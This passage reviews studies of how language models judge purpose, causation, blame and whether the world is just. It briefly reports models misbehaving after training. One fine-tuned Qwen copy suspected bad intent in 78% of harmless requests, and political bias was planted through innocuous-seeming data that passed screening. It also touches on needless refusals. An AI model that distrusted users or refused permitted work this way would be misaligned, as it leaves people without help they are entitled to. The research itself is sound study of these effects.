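Supernatural belief also rose. The models rated whether 13 things, including ghosts, astrology and karma, are real, from 0 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely"). Ratings averaged 1.20 in the unaltered models, 1.63 with the refusal pattern suppressed and 2.11 with the consciousness pattern strengthened. The question about karma, which the survey also called "cosmic justice", is the closest to just-world belief. Its average rose from 1.32 to 1.84 and about 2.1 under the same two changes, the latter just above "probably real". Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training reduces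 models' tendency to attribute minds to themselves and other nonhuman things, and reduces their spiritual belief along with it.

The results for the strengthened consciousness pattern are less persuasive than their size suggests. The researchers chose the strength of this change partly by how much it raised the models' ratings of their own consciousness, so the increase in the first row partly reflects that choice. The altered models also stopped distinguishing between items, giving televisions and cars nearly the same rating as humans. All 13 supernatural items ended between 2.05 and 2.16, with vampires level with karma. This looks more like a tendency to answer "probably" than a set of beliefs about cosmic justice.

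Suppressing the refusal pattern gives better evidence, because the models still rated animals well above technology and hypnotism well above the Loch Ness monster. It also left their scores on tests of general knowledge and of reasoning about people's thoughts almost unchanged. But a model with its refusals suppressed may simply be more likely to say yes, and it differs from a model that never had safety training.

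The averages also hide large differences between the models. Unaltered Llama rated the minds of mountains, oceans and other natural things at 5.73, more than twice the human average, while the two Gemma models rated them at 0.76 and 0.41. The models' average in the table is close to the human one because one model scored far above people and two scored far below. Post-training therefore does not push every model below people on this measure.

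Kim and colleagues could also compare internal activity before and after post-training, but only for Llama. After post-training, the pattern for attributing minds was more strongly opposed to the pattern for refusing harmful requests. Statements about the physical properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability, showed no significant change. This supports a specific link between safety training and talk of minds, but the researchers leave open whether that link produces the models' answers about the supernatural.

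These results may help explain low Alive scores. On one account, people see purposes in nature because they see minds there that could have them. In studies by Roberts, Handley and Polito, anthropomorphism and belief in supernatural agents each predicted acceptance of unwarranted purposes, which fits this account. If language models link minds and purposes in a similar way, training that discourages them from attributing minds would also make them less likely to agree that everything happens on purpose.

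That connection is an inference from separate studies. Kim and colleagues did not use the Alive scale or ask the models to explain natural events, and Lopez-Sola and colleagues did not measure how far their models attribute minds to things. The rise in belief in karma adds little support, because many believers think karma works without anyone intending the outcome. A direct test would be to give the PI-18 to the same models before and after each alteration.

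### Beliefs that spread from further training

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of texts. This can change the model's answers on subjects the new texts don't cover, including what the world as a whole is like.

Kumar and colleagues measured such changes with the 99-statement inventory, which has a Meaningful scale as well as Just and Intentional. They used generated news articles, forum threads and other texts about AI users, each in four matched versions. The users were helpful in one version, exploitative in another, pursued legitimate goals of their own in a third, and simply wanted to finish a task in the fourth. The researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on about 12,400 documents from each version, and repeated the training three times per version.

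Documents about helpful users raised the model's Good and Safe scores, which reflect how it describes the world as a whole, and documents about exploitative users lowered them. In a repeat of the experiment with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, Good averaged 2.8 after the helpful documents and 2.1 after the exploitative ones, while Safe averaged 2.5 and 1.4 respectively.

The main findings concern Good and Safe, and neither can be used as a measure of Just. Someone who considers the world dangerous may still think that victims brought their trouble on themselves, and Lerner's theory even predicts that observers will blame a victim more if they feel threatened by that person's suffering.

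The same study included a control experiment whose texts would suit a test of just-world belief. To check whether gloomy text alone would make a model suspicious of its users, Kumar and colleagues trained two more copies on emotional stories about good or bad luck that nobody caused, such as a late frost that spared one vineyard or killed every bud in it. Gloomy text alone did not have that effect. When these copies described users in their own words, they portrayed them as manipulative 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the copies trained on exploitative users, so the subject of the training text mattered as well as its mood. The experiment does not show whether thousands of stories about undeserved misfortune make a model less inclined to think that people get what they deserve.

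Training texts can also instil a belief without stating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied six beliefs about the self: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. They trained ten models on a few hundred short reactions that a person with one of these beliefs might have to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies.

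The researchers then tested the models on 96 everyday situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The questions covered several kinds of response, such as coping, memory and explanations of events. On the kinds absent from training, the models chose each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average before training. After training on a belief, they chose the matching reply 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. For explanations of events alone, the rise was 10 to 24 points.

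A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies explains only part of this result. Among replies with the same positive or negative tone as the trained belief, the models picked the exact belief about half the time, compared with one third for an equal split. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" ones to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that they had answered correctly.

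Wu and colleagues did not test beliefs about the world. Attributing one's own failure to a lack of ability is different from thinking that a stranger deserved to fail. But in further tests on three of the models, judgments about other people changed by similar amounts, even for a person who never appeared in the training data. Fine-tuning a model on a character who often blames himself might therefore also affect how it explains other people's failures.

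Political slant can spread in a similar way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used a set of 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The answers were factually defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of training data. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers moved its views to the right on most of the other topics tested, which included criminal justice and medicine. Fine-tuning on the left-leaning answers moved them to the left. Even answers about musical taste, with country music on one side and pop, indie and hip-hop on the other, produced political shifts.

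One example resembles a just-world judgment about a whole group. When the researchers asked the model trained on right-leaning economics what it thought about Black people, it attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. Attributing unequal outcomes to the people who experience them makes those outcomes look earned. However, this is a single answer that the researchers chose to show how extreme the outputs could become, and they did not measure just-world belief.

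The same training also made the model's answers more extreme in both political directions. Its extremity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions probing hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on those probing hard-left views. Some of the effect was evidently a greater tendency to give extreme answers of any kind.

Graham and colleagues also placed five of the training examples in the model's instructions instead of training on them. This shifted the answers in the same direction as training did, but by less. A model's answers can therefore change with the text it is given, even when the model itself stays the same.

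### Assigned roles and a contemplative prompt

Lopez-Sola and colleagues first tested such shifts by giving the models a role in a single sentence. Telling a model that it was an AI agent or a philosopher did not affect its scores on any of the four PI-18 scales. Telling it that it was a tax accountant, with or without adding that it helped clients evade taxes, produced small changes. The tax evasion role lowered Good and Safe scores but raised Alive scores, so a model can describe the world as more purposeful without describing it as better. This result covers seven models because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the role every time.

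The same sentences had more effect on the second questionnaire, which covers subjects such as authority, morality and the nature of the universe. The models' answers more often described reality as having a spiritual dimension in the philosopher role, and more often favoured hierarchy in the tax accountant role. The questionnaires may therefore differ in how easily a role can change the answers, and a single "worldview" score for a model would hide that difference.

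A longer, 171-word prompt changed the PI-18 scores more. Its instructions were to be mindful, to see nothing as having a fixed essence, to separate self from others less, and to care for all beings. Safe and Alive both rose closer to the human average, with effect sizes (Hedges' g) of 0.58 and 0.63. Hedges' g measures the average change relative to how much the results varied, not in points on the questionnaire's scale.

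On the second questionnaire, the largest changes matched the outlook described in the prompt. With the prompt, models more often said that nature is conscious and less often said that humans are innately inclined to evil. The simplest explanation is that they were following instructions, so the new answers don't necessarily reflect a change in belief.

### Long conversations between copies of a model

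To test a less direct influence, the researchers had two copies of the same model exchange 60 messages, starting from "Hello!", under a prompt that left them free to discuss anything. They ran five such conversations for each of six models. They then placed a finished conversation before each questionnaire item, as if the model had just taken part in it.

Scores rose on all four PI-18 scales, including Alive, and moved closer to the human range. On the second questionnaire, the models became less likely to choose mechanism as the best way to understand complex phenomena and more likely to say that nature has some form of consciousness.

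Neither change on the second questionnaire amounts to a preference for teleological explanations. The alternatives to mechanism were sorting things into types, seeing how parts fit into a whole and looking at the particular context, none of which mentions purpose. The option about nature comes closer because it covers "awareness, intentionality, or inherent purposiveness", but the question includes organisms as part of nature, so a model could choose this option because animals are aware of their surroundings.

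Many of the conversations ended in profuse gratitude and abstract, meditative language. Anthropic reported this pattern in 2025 among copies of its Claude models left to talk freely, and called it the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to settle into. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in three models from other companies: Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In one example, two copies of Gemini finished by repeating the word "Presence" to each other. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers added for this part, mostly did not reach this state. One pair of Grok copies spent its conversation following a lawsuit about floods through successive appeals.

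It is tempting to conclude that spiritual talk makes models see more purpose in the world, but several features of the experiment stand in the way:

- The opening prompt raised the scores by itself, though by less than the full conversation did.
- All four scales rose, so the conversations may have made the models' answers more positive in general.
- The 21 conversations that reached the blissful state came mostly from different models than the nine that did not, so the topic of conversation and the choice of model are hard to separate. Most scores rose in both groups.
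- Each model answered the second questionnaire after only one of its conversations, so a peculiarity of that conversation could have affected all its answers.

A simple increase in agreement cannot explain the whole pattern. It would leave the evenly balanced Safe scale roughly unchanged, but the models' Safe scores rose.

### Evidence that judgments change too

Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested how models respond to requests for harmful information and whether they needlessly refuse harmless ones. After the conversations, every model with room for improvement gave safe responses more often, although GPT-4.1 nano barely changed. But a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so much of the improvement may come from having any long conversation beforehand.

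Models that moved further towards moral relativism under the various prompts also tended to give safe responses more often (a correlation of 0.66). But this was the strongest of 39 correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they examined. Models that moved further in this direction also tended to refuse harmless requests more often. In these tests, no model had to assign blame, explain an accident or estimate a risk, so the results don't show whether a higher Alive score would change any of those judgments.

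Kumar and colleagues asked their fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B to judge the intentions behind requests. The copies trained on documents about exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, while no other version did so in more than 2%. For requests that could serve either good or bad ends, the researchers supplied five earlier requests from the same user. The copies trained on the other three kinds of document were 26 to 29 percentage points more suspicious when the earlier requests pointed to exploitation than when they pointed to a wish to help others. The copies trained on documents about exploitative users did not adjust, because they already suspected nearly everyone.

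In this case, a belief acquired in training distorted the model's judgments of individuals, and evidence about the individual did little to correct the distortion. However, the documents had taught the model a belief about the same group it then judged. Just-world belief is more general, so it would affect the judgment of a particular victim less directly. A comparable experiment would train one copy of the model on documents that present misfortune as deserved and another on documents that present it as undeserved, then ask both to judge the same victims.

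## Explaining by purpose and seeing causes in coincidence

A model that rejects "everything happens for a reason" may still favour an explanation based on purpose when asked why a particular animal has a long finger. It may also assume that someone finished a job they started, or credit a pill with recoveries that were just as common without it. Researchers have tested language models for each of these tendencies, mostly in separate studies with different models.

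### Why some purposes sound right

People do not accept every explanation by purpose. For example, adults quickly reject the claim that animals grow fur because they need to smell things. Liquin and Lombrozo propose in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* that people judge such claims by structure-function fit, the match between a thing's form and its supposed purpose. On this account, adults reject the claim about fur quickly because soft, dense hairs are no use for smelling.

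One of their examples is the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar with a very long, thin middle finger. It taps on logs to find grubs and pulls them out with this finger. According to a legend of the Sakalava people, the aye-aye enters houses at night and uses the finger to cut a sleeping person's aortic vein. A long, thin finger would suit either purpose, so both explanations have good fit. But only the grubs explain why the finger exists, because ancestors with longer, thinner fingers got more food and left more offspring. Good fit can also mislead in more ordinary cases, such as noses, which hold up glasses very well but don't exist for that purpose.

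Fit is useful because it lets people judge an explanation without knowing a thing's history. In five studies with 852 participants, Liquin and Lombrozo found that people relied less on details of the mechanism when they also knew the function. Participants accepted scientifically unwarranted purposes more often when the fit was good, whether or not they had to answer by a deadline. Fit also mattered outside biology. This may be why "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is harder to reject than the sentence about fur.

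Some traits, such as birds' wings, can be correctly explained by their function. *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education* (2020) argues that explanations based on natural selection inherently refer to what a trait does. On this view, students' mistake is to assume design rather than to mention a function. A test of teleological bias therefore needs to use purposes that science rejects.

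### Gemini models and fictional traits

Kędra, in *Mechanistic vs. Teleological Explanations in LLMs*, a University of Warsaw bachelor's thesis from June 2026, applied these ideas to language models. In four experiments, two models from Google's Gemini family evaluated explanations of fictional biological traits. The experiments tested:

- whether the models preferred purposes or mechanisms
- whether information about function made them less sensitive to details of the mechanism
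- whether poor fit made a purpose less appealing
- whether the models distinguished an explanation's intuitive appeal from its causal adequacy

The models strongly preferred mechanistic explanations and were also sensitive to structure-function fit and causal adequacy. Kędra concludes that the models do not reproduce the human teleological bias.

People, by contrast, tend to prefer explanations by purpose. In earlier research that Liquin and Lombrozo describe, children and adults typically preferred to explain that eyes exist "so people and animals can see" rather than describe the cells that form them. The Gemini models differed from the average person, but this does not make them more accurate, since both kinds of explanation can be right for a living thing. Someone who asks why the aye-aye has such a long finger may learn more from hearing that it helps the animal reach grubs than from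 hearing which genes produce it. The result also doesn't show how the models would explain rocks or rivers, for which only the mechanism is correct.

### A substitute for time pressure

The sentences that Kelemen and her colleagues used with adults would fill that gap, but no published study appears to have given them to language models. The sentences would be easy to reuse. The deadline is harder to reproduce, because telling a model that it has three seconds does not put it under time pressure.

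The closest substitute is to compare a model's immediate answers with those it gives after writing out its reasoning. A standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so requiring a one-word answer limits how much computation it can do before answering. Researchers could also surround each sentence with irrelevant text, which loosely resembles distracting a person.

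Such a test would need good control sentences, because a model that answers immediately might accept more false sentences of every kind, as hurried people did in the study by Roberts and colleagues. It should also include newly written sentences, because Kelemen's are in the scientific literature and a model may have learned the expected answers there.

### From "was building" to "built"

One study has already compared immediate and reasoned answers on teleological bias, but it used the term in a different sense, to mean a model's tendency to assume that people who were working towards a goal reached it.

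"The boy was running in the park" implies that the boy ran, but "The carpenter was building a gazebo" does not imply that the carpenter finished it. This difference is the imperfective paradox. Linguists call verbs such as "build" telic because the action has a natural endpoint, and verbs such as "run" atelic because any stretch of running already counts as running.

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested this distinction on seven small open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They prepared 400 pairs of sentences from 100 telic and 100 atelic verbs. Each model read the first sentence and judged whether the second was true, false or unknown. They instructed each model to use only the text and make no common-sense assumptions. The table gives one example of each type, with the share of "true" answers averaged across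 the models.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Correct answer | "True" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The carpenter was building a gazebo | The carpenter built a gazebo | Unknown | 91% |
| The carpenter was building a gazebo, but a storm destroyed the unfinished frame | The carpenter built a gazebo | False | 54% |
| The athletes were running on the track | The athletes ran on the track | True | 99% |
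| The athletes were running on the track when hail interrupted them | The athletes ran on the track | True | 93% |

When the text left the outcome open, six of the seven models inferred completion at least 94% of the time, and the seventh, Qwen2.5, did so 53% of the time. Even when the text described an interruption that prevented completion, the models answered "true" in about half of cases.

Ma and Miyao also divided the telic verbs into four classes. They give average accuracy for three of these when the text described an interruption:

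| Class of verb | Example | Number of verbs | Correct answers after an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to a goal | cross | 8 | 46% |
| Change of state | repair | 44 | 21% |
| Creation | build | 39 | 18% |

The fourth class, consumption, had nine verbs such as "eat". When the outcome was open, accuracy on motion verbs was only about 7 percentage points higher than on creation verbs. There were only eight motion verbs, so a few unusual ones could account for much of either difference.

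### Why the models assume completion

Ma and Miyao suggest that a model may learn from its training text to expect people to finish what they start, because writers tend to mention a goal when it matters to the outcome and their stories often imply success. They suggest that this expectation is strongest for creation verbs because success brings a new object into existence.

They also argue that the models can distinguish "was building" from "built" but that the models' expectations override the difference. To test this, they measured how similarly a language model represents the two forms of each verb. The forms were slightly less similar for creation verbs than for motion verbs, although the seven models made more errors on creation verbs. However, the measurements came from BERT, an older model that was not one of the seven. The relationship also rests on only four verb classes and was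 not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

Ma and Miyao also consider a simpler explanation, that the models may treat "was doing" as implying "did" for every verb. This would give the right answer for running and the wrong one for building, without any expectation about goals. It could explain most of the results where the text mentioned no interruption. It can't explain everything, because interruptions cut "true" answers from 91% to 54% for telic verbs but hardly changed them for atelic verbs.

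The standard in this study is a theory of what sentences logically imply, and no people took the test for comparison. Ma and Miyao acknowledge that ordinary speakers may judge some sentences differently. For example, their telic verbs include "sweep" and "mix", and someone who was sweeping a floor has arguably swept at least part of it.

Model size made a large difference. Among five versions of Qwen2.5, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, always inferred completion when the outcome was open. The versions with 32 and 72 billion parameters did so 9% and 16% of the time, and still accepted more than 90% of valid inferences about activities such as running. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so the results for small models are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

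### What written reasoning changed

When Ma and Miyao asked the models to reason before answering, most models inferred completion far less often, but many also began to reject valid inferences. The table shows the share of "true" answers when the text mentioned no interruption.

| Model | Telic verbs, immediate answer | Telic verbs, after reasoning | Atelic verbs, immediate answer | Atelic verbs, after reasoning |
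|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94% | 2% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 33% | 98% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53% | 3% | 97% | 37% |
| GLM-4 9B | 97% | 62% | 100% | 97% |

Gemma appeared to overcome the problem on telic verbs, but its answers about atelic verbs show that it had mostly become less likely to call any statement true. GLM-4 improved less on telic verbs but kept nearly all its correct answers on atelic ones. In models, as in hurried people, a general change in how often they agree can look like a change in one particular belief.

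Reasoning helped six of the seven models distinguish atelic from telic verbs somewhat better, widening the gap between their rates of "true" answers for the two kinds. Qwen2.5's gap instead shrank from 44 to 34 percentage points. The instructions may have encouraged doubt, because they told the models to consider whether the action had an endpoint and whether it was completed. A more forceful prompt, which asked for three ways the action could fail, led Llama to reject every inference about atelic verbs.

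Ma and Miyao's results don't show that models see purpose in nature, so they are compatible with the preference for mechanisms that Kędra found. The carpenter does have a purpose, and the error is to assume that the carpenter achieved it. Someone could be certain that rivers have no purpose and still assume that the gazebo got built. An endpoint also need not be anyone's goal, since ice can melt completely without anyone intending it.

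### Measuring whether a cause makes a difference

People can also see a connection in a coincidence without seeing a purpose in it. In an illusion of causality, someone judges that one thing causes another when the data show no relation between them. The two tendencies may be connected in people. Ongchoco, Castiello and Corlett (2023) link excessive teleological thinking to faults in associative learning, which is how people learn that one event tends to go with another.

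Suppose 100 people have the same illness and 80 of them take a new medicine. A contingency table sorts them by whether they took it and whether they recovered.

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Sixty people took the medicine and got better, which sounds impressive. But people who did not take it recovered just as often. Psychologists express this comparison as:

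ΔP = P(outcome given cause) − P(outcome given no cause)

Here ΔP is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so recovery was equally common with and without the medicine. If only 5 of the 20 untreated people had recovered, ΔP would be 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, suggesting that the medicine might help. If 18 of them had recovered, ΔP would be 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15, suggesting that the medicine might do harm.

ΔP describes the data but does not establish what caused what. If the people who took the medicine were already sicker, it might have helped them even though the recovery rates were equal. A small untreated group also makes the comparison uncertain. In experiments on causal illusions, psychologists usually treat zero as the correct rating of a medicine when ΔP is zero, and count any higher rating as some degree of illusion.

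### Two studies of older models

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues gave this task to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024). Each of the 1,000 problems listed 20 to 100 patients and had a ΔP of zero. In most problems, the model played a doctor and rated the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), replying only with a number.

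GPT-4o mini gave an average rating of 75, Claude 43 and Gemini 34. Gemini answered zero in 28.5% of cases and Claude in 12.1%, while GPT-4o mini never did.

Results on two other tasks were more mixed. In one, the models wrote headlines for 1,000 research summaries that reported meaningless correlations. When they wrote as journalists, 35.4% of GPT-4o mini's headlines, 28.9% of Gemini's and 17.5% of Claude's implied, at least tentatively, that one thing caused the other. An earlier study found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people, a higher rate than Claude's but lower than the other two models'.

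The other task concerned superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The models read two testimonies, one in which the bad luck began before the supposed cause and another that pointed to a more ordinary explanation. They then rated how likely the outcome was, given the cause. GPT-4o mini averaged 57, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. These ratings are hard to interpret because they cover only the first term of ΔP. People sometimes have bad luck whether or not they break a mirror, so a rating above zero does not imply that breaking the mirror caused the bad luck.

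Ten months later, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) published *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, a paper with the same main title, in which they ran each medical problem ten times on the same three models. The averages were nearly unchanged at 76, 41 and 33, so the earlier results were not due to chance variation in single answers.

Prior knowledge doesn't explain the high ratings either. Some problems involved established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, which a doctor would have good reason to rate above zero whatever a short list of patients showed. But the models gave ratings at least as high to invented treatments, for which no prior knowledge existed.

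Other features of the task make it harder to say how strong the illusion is:

- The scale labels 50 as "quite effective" and allows nothing below zero, so any uncertainty pushes the average up. The 2025 study acknowledges that models may also avoid extreme numbers.
- Every problem had a ΔP of zero. Without some treatments that worked, there is no way to tell whether the models would have rated an effective treatment higher.
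- The models could not write out a count of up to 100 patients before answering.
- The example that the 2025 study prints opens with 13 treated patients who all recovered, and the order may have affected the rating. The researchers themselves propose testing this.

The same example also shows how little a ΔP of zero can establish. Thirteen of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did three of the six who did not. (The study's summary gives recovery rates of 80%, but the listed patients work out at 50% in both groups.) With only six untreated patients, a doctor could reasonably be unsure whether the medicine worked. That doubt might justify a low rating or a request for more data, but hardly the 75 that GPT-4o mini typically gave.

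No one appears to have published a repeat of this task with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have run related tests on newer models, and the results give some idea of whether the problem persists.

### Newer models and unequal amounts of evidence

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, with about 100 people on each of three tasks. In the first, participants read 39 statements about the behaviour of animals in two communities and then chose a teammate from one of them. The larger community had 18 good and 8 bad behaviours, and the smaller had 9 good and 4 bad. Good behaviours made up 69% of both, so ΔP is again zero, although participants here made a choice instead of a judgment about causes.

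People chose the smaller community 46% of the time. The models chose it 15% of the time on average, with GPT-5 at 13% and GPT-5.2 at 12%. In a similar task about investing in one of two companies, people chose the smaller one 40% of the time and the models 31%. The models varied more on this task, with GPT-5 choosing the smaller company 9% of the time, GPT-5.2 43% and Gemma 2 66%.

Mai and colleagues conclude that the models link frequent good news with the group they read about most. However, preferring the larger community can also be sensible. A cautious chooser might start by assuming that about half of any group's behaviour is good, then adjust that estimate with each report. Representing this assumption as one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad report for each community gives 19 good reports out of 28 (68%) for the larger and 10 out of 15 (67%) for the smaller. The difference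 is tiny, but someone who always acts on it will choose the larger community every time.

A control version provides better evidence because it gave the smaller community a slightly higher share of good behaviour, 69% against 67%. The four models in this version still chose the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 31% of the time, compared with 41% when the two communities had equal numbers of reports and equal shares of good behaviour. The number of reports therefore seems to have influenced the choice, although some of the preference for the other community was present even when the numbers were equal. A cautious person could still reasonably doubt a two-point advantage that rests on 13 reports.

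The models took the rates into account. When the two communities had equal numbers of reports but different shares of good behaviour, all four models usually chose the one with the larger share.

### Suspecting a hidden connection

The third task comes closest to measuring whether participants see intention behind events. Participants read two ambiguous stories and rated how strongly the events were connected, from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". One story was about a surge of emails before a promotion decision, and the other was about a visit by business owners before prices changed.

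People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5 averaged 5.54, and GPT-5.2, the newest model, was among the most likely to see a connection, with an average of 6.24. The models also responded to evidence. GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.55 when the decisions came before the emails and the visit, and rose to 6.98 when the story included direct evidence of a connection.

Mai and colleagues treat 4 as the correct rating for the ambiguous stories because nothing in them proves a connection. But suspicious timing can make a connection more likely than not without proving it, so a rating above 4 is not necessarily an error. People's average was also above 4. The results clearly show that most of the models were more suspicious than people. The size of any error is less certain, although GPT-5.2 rated suggestive timing almost as highly as direct evidence.

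This pattern contrasts with models' low scores on belief in a purposeful universe, but the two results are compatible. A model can reject claims of cosmic purpose and still readily suggest that business owners are fixing prices.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced their differences from people but did not remove them. On the ambiguous stories, their average rating fell from about 24% to 11% above the human average. In the community task, the gap in how often they chose the smaller group narrowed from 31 to 20 percentage points.

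Mai and colleagues also altered the internal activity of three open models. They identified how this activity changed when a prompt reminded the models to consider uncertainty, then reproduced part of that change without the reminder. Gemma's rating of the ambiguous stories fell from 5.12 to 4.04, and Llama's from 5.94 to 4.48. But they did not report how the altered models rated stories with direct evidence of a connection. As in Ma and Miyao's experiment, more cautious answers are an improvement only if the model still answers confidently when the evidence is clear.

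### When the model knows the possible causes

Models do better when a problem states which causes are possible. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) tested more than 20 models on problems where either of two independent causes could produce an effect. They compared the models with 48 undergraduates from an earlier study.

Suppose rain or a street-cleaning truck can make a road wet, and the truck's schedule has nothing to do with the weather. If the road is wet and you learn that it rained, it becomes less likely that the truck came by, because the rain already accounts for the water. Psychologists call this explaining away. If you don't know whether the road is wet, learning that it rained should not change your estimate for the truck.

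People depart from both principles. The undergraduates rated one cause only about 10 percentage points less likely when the other was present than when it was absent. They also treated the two causes as related when they had no information about the effect, which resembles an illusory connection. Most of the models showed much stronger explaining away and treated the independent causes as unrelated.

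Irrelevant text made the models more likely to connect independent causes, though still less likely than people to do so. It also weakened explaining away in many models, but step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments hardly changed with the wording, the irrelevant text or the type of answer.

These findings are compatible with the results on medicines and ambiguous stories, because a model may reason well from a causal rule it is given and still be too quick to infer one. Dettki and colleagues told the models what could cause the effect and that the causes were independent. Carro and colleagues and Mai and colleagues left the models to decide whether there was any connection.

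Following the stated rule closely can also be a weakness. Most of the models treated the listed causes as nearly sufficient to produce the effect and gave little weight to causes the problem did not mention, while people gave them more. Because the problems did not specify exact probabilities, neither approach was simply wrong. But accounts of real accidents and illnesses rarely list every cause, so a model that reasons this way may settle too quickly on the one its user mentions.

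## Success, failure and who deserves help

Deciding what caused an outcome is often only the first step in judging the people involved. Suppose a student fails an exam because she missed most of her classes to look after a sick parent. Her absences caused the failure, but her responsibility for it depends on how much choice she had. Whether she should get a free second attempt is a separate question, and a teacher could say yes while still holding her partly responsible.

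Attribution theory, a branch of psychology, studies how people explain outcomes such as success and failure. In 1958 Fritz Heider distinguished internal causes, such as a person's effort or ability, from external ones, such as luck or the difficulty of the task. Bernard Weiner later also distinguished causes people can control from those they can't. Effort and ability are both internal, but people can usually control only their effort. In Weiner's account, observers hold people responsible mainly for what they could control, and are less inclined to help people who could have avoided their failure.

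Someone who believes in a just world thinks people generally get what they deserve. They would therefore attribute both success and failure to internal causes, seeing winners as hard-working or able and losers as lazy or incapable. They would also think losers have a weaker claim to help, because losers brought their trouble on themselves. However, wanting to help blameless people first does not by itself show just-world belief, since someone may want to reward effort precisely because it so often goes unrewarded.

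### Telling responsibility from blame

In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how closely 32 models follow human judgments of responsibility and blame. In one of their stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers and chooses that building anyway. A soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order, and they are injured. All three helped cause the injuries, but they differed in what they knew and how freely they acted. Models rate each person's responsibility and blame separately, on a four-step scale from "no" to "high".

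The researchers compared the models' answers with those of two psychology experts, using only the 7,639 questions on which both experts gave the same answer. Grok 4.3 came closest, giving the same rating as the experts 58% of the time. Most models matched the experts' exact rating more often for responsibility than for blame. However, they were better at ranking the people in a story by blame than by responsibility, often matching the experts on who deserved more blame but not on how much.

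The researchers also altered the internal activity of five small open models. Strengthening the pattern for intention, or the one for a duty to prevent harm, reliably raised the models' ratings of responsibility and blame. The pattern for control had the least consistent effect, although control is central to Weiner's account. These models may therefore reach humanlike ratings without weighing each consideration as people do.

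### Crediting success and excusing failure

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) studied the first step, choosing a cause. They had GPT-4o write 400 short descriptions of success or failure in ten areas of life, such as education, sport and healthcare. They then produced 140,000 prompts by varying the person's name, gender, race, religion and nationality. In a typical prompt, a person of a stated nationality has won a national mathematics competition. The model being tested then chooses among four explanations: effort, ability, task difficulty and luck.

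The main tests used three open models: Aya Expanse 8B, Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers recorded how probable each explanation was as the model's answer, and combined the four probabilities into one measure:

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

A positive d means the model favours internal explanations, and a negative d means it favours external ones. The table gives a worked example with invented probabilities.

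| Explanation | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| High or low effort | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| High or low ability | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Easy or difficult task | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Good or bad luck | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |

This invented model credits people for their successes and excuses their failures. Raj and colleagues found the same tendency overall in the real models. Crediting success fits just-world reasoning, but excusing failure does not, because just-world reasoning predicts a positive d in both columns. Psychologists have long proposed that people explain their own failures by circumstances and other people's by character, so a model that attributes a stranger's failure to a hard exam explains it much as people explain their own.

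The overall tendency varies greatly between models. Aya, the smallest of the three, favoured external explanations for both success and failure, while Qwen and Llama relied most on effort. In a comparison of three Llama models, the version with 1 billion parameters gave more external explanations for failure than for success. The version with 70 billion did the reverse, tending to blame people for failing and to attribute their successes to circumstances. This contradicts the article's own summary that models credit success and excuse failure, which is true only on average.

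The answers also changed when two people attempted the same task. When both failed, all three models moved towards internal explanations of the failure, and Aya and Llama did the same when both succeeded. Of the results, this shift looks most like just-world reasoning, because it makes both success and failure seem more earned. It also runs against the evidence in the prompt, since two people failing the same exam makes it more likely that the exam was hard.

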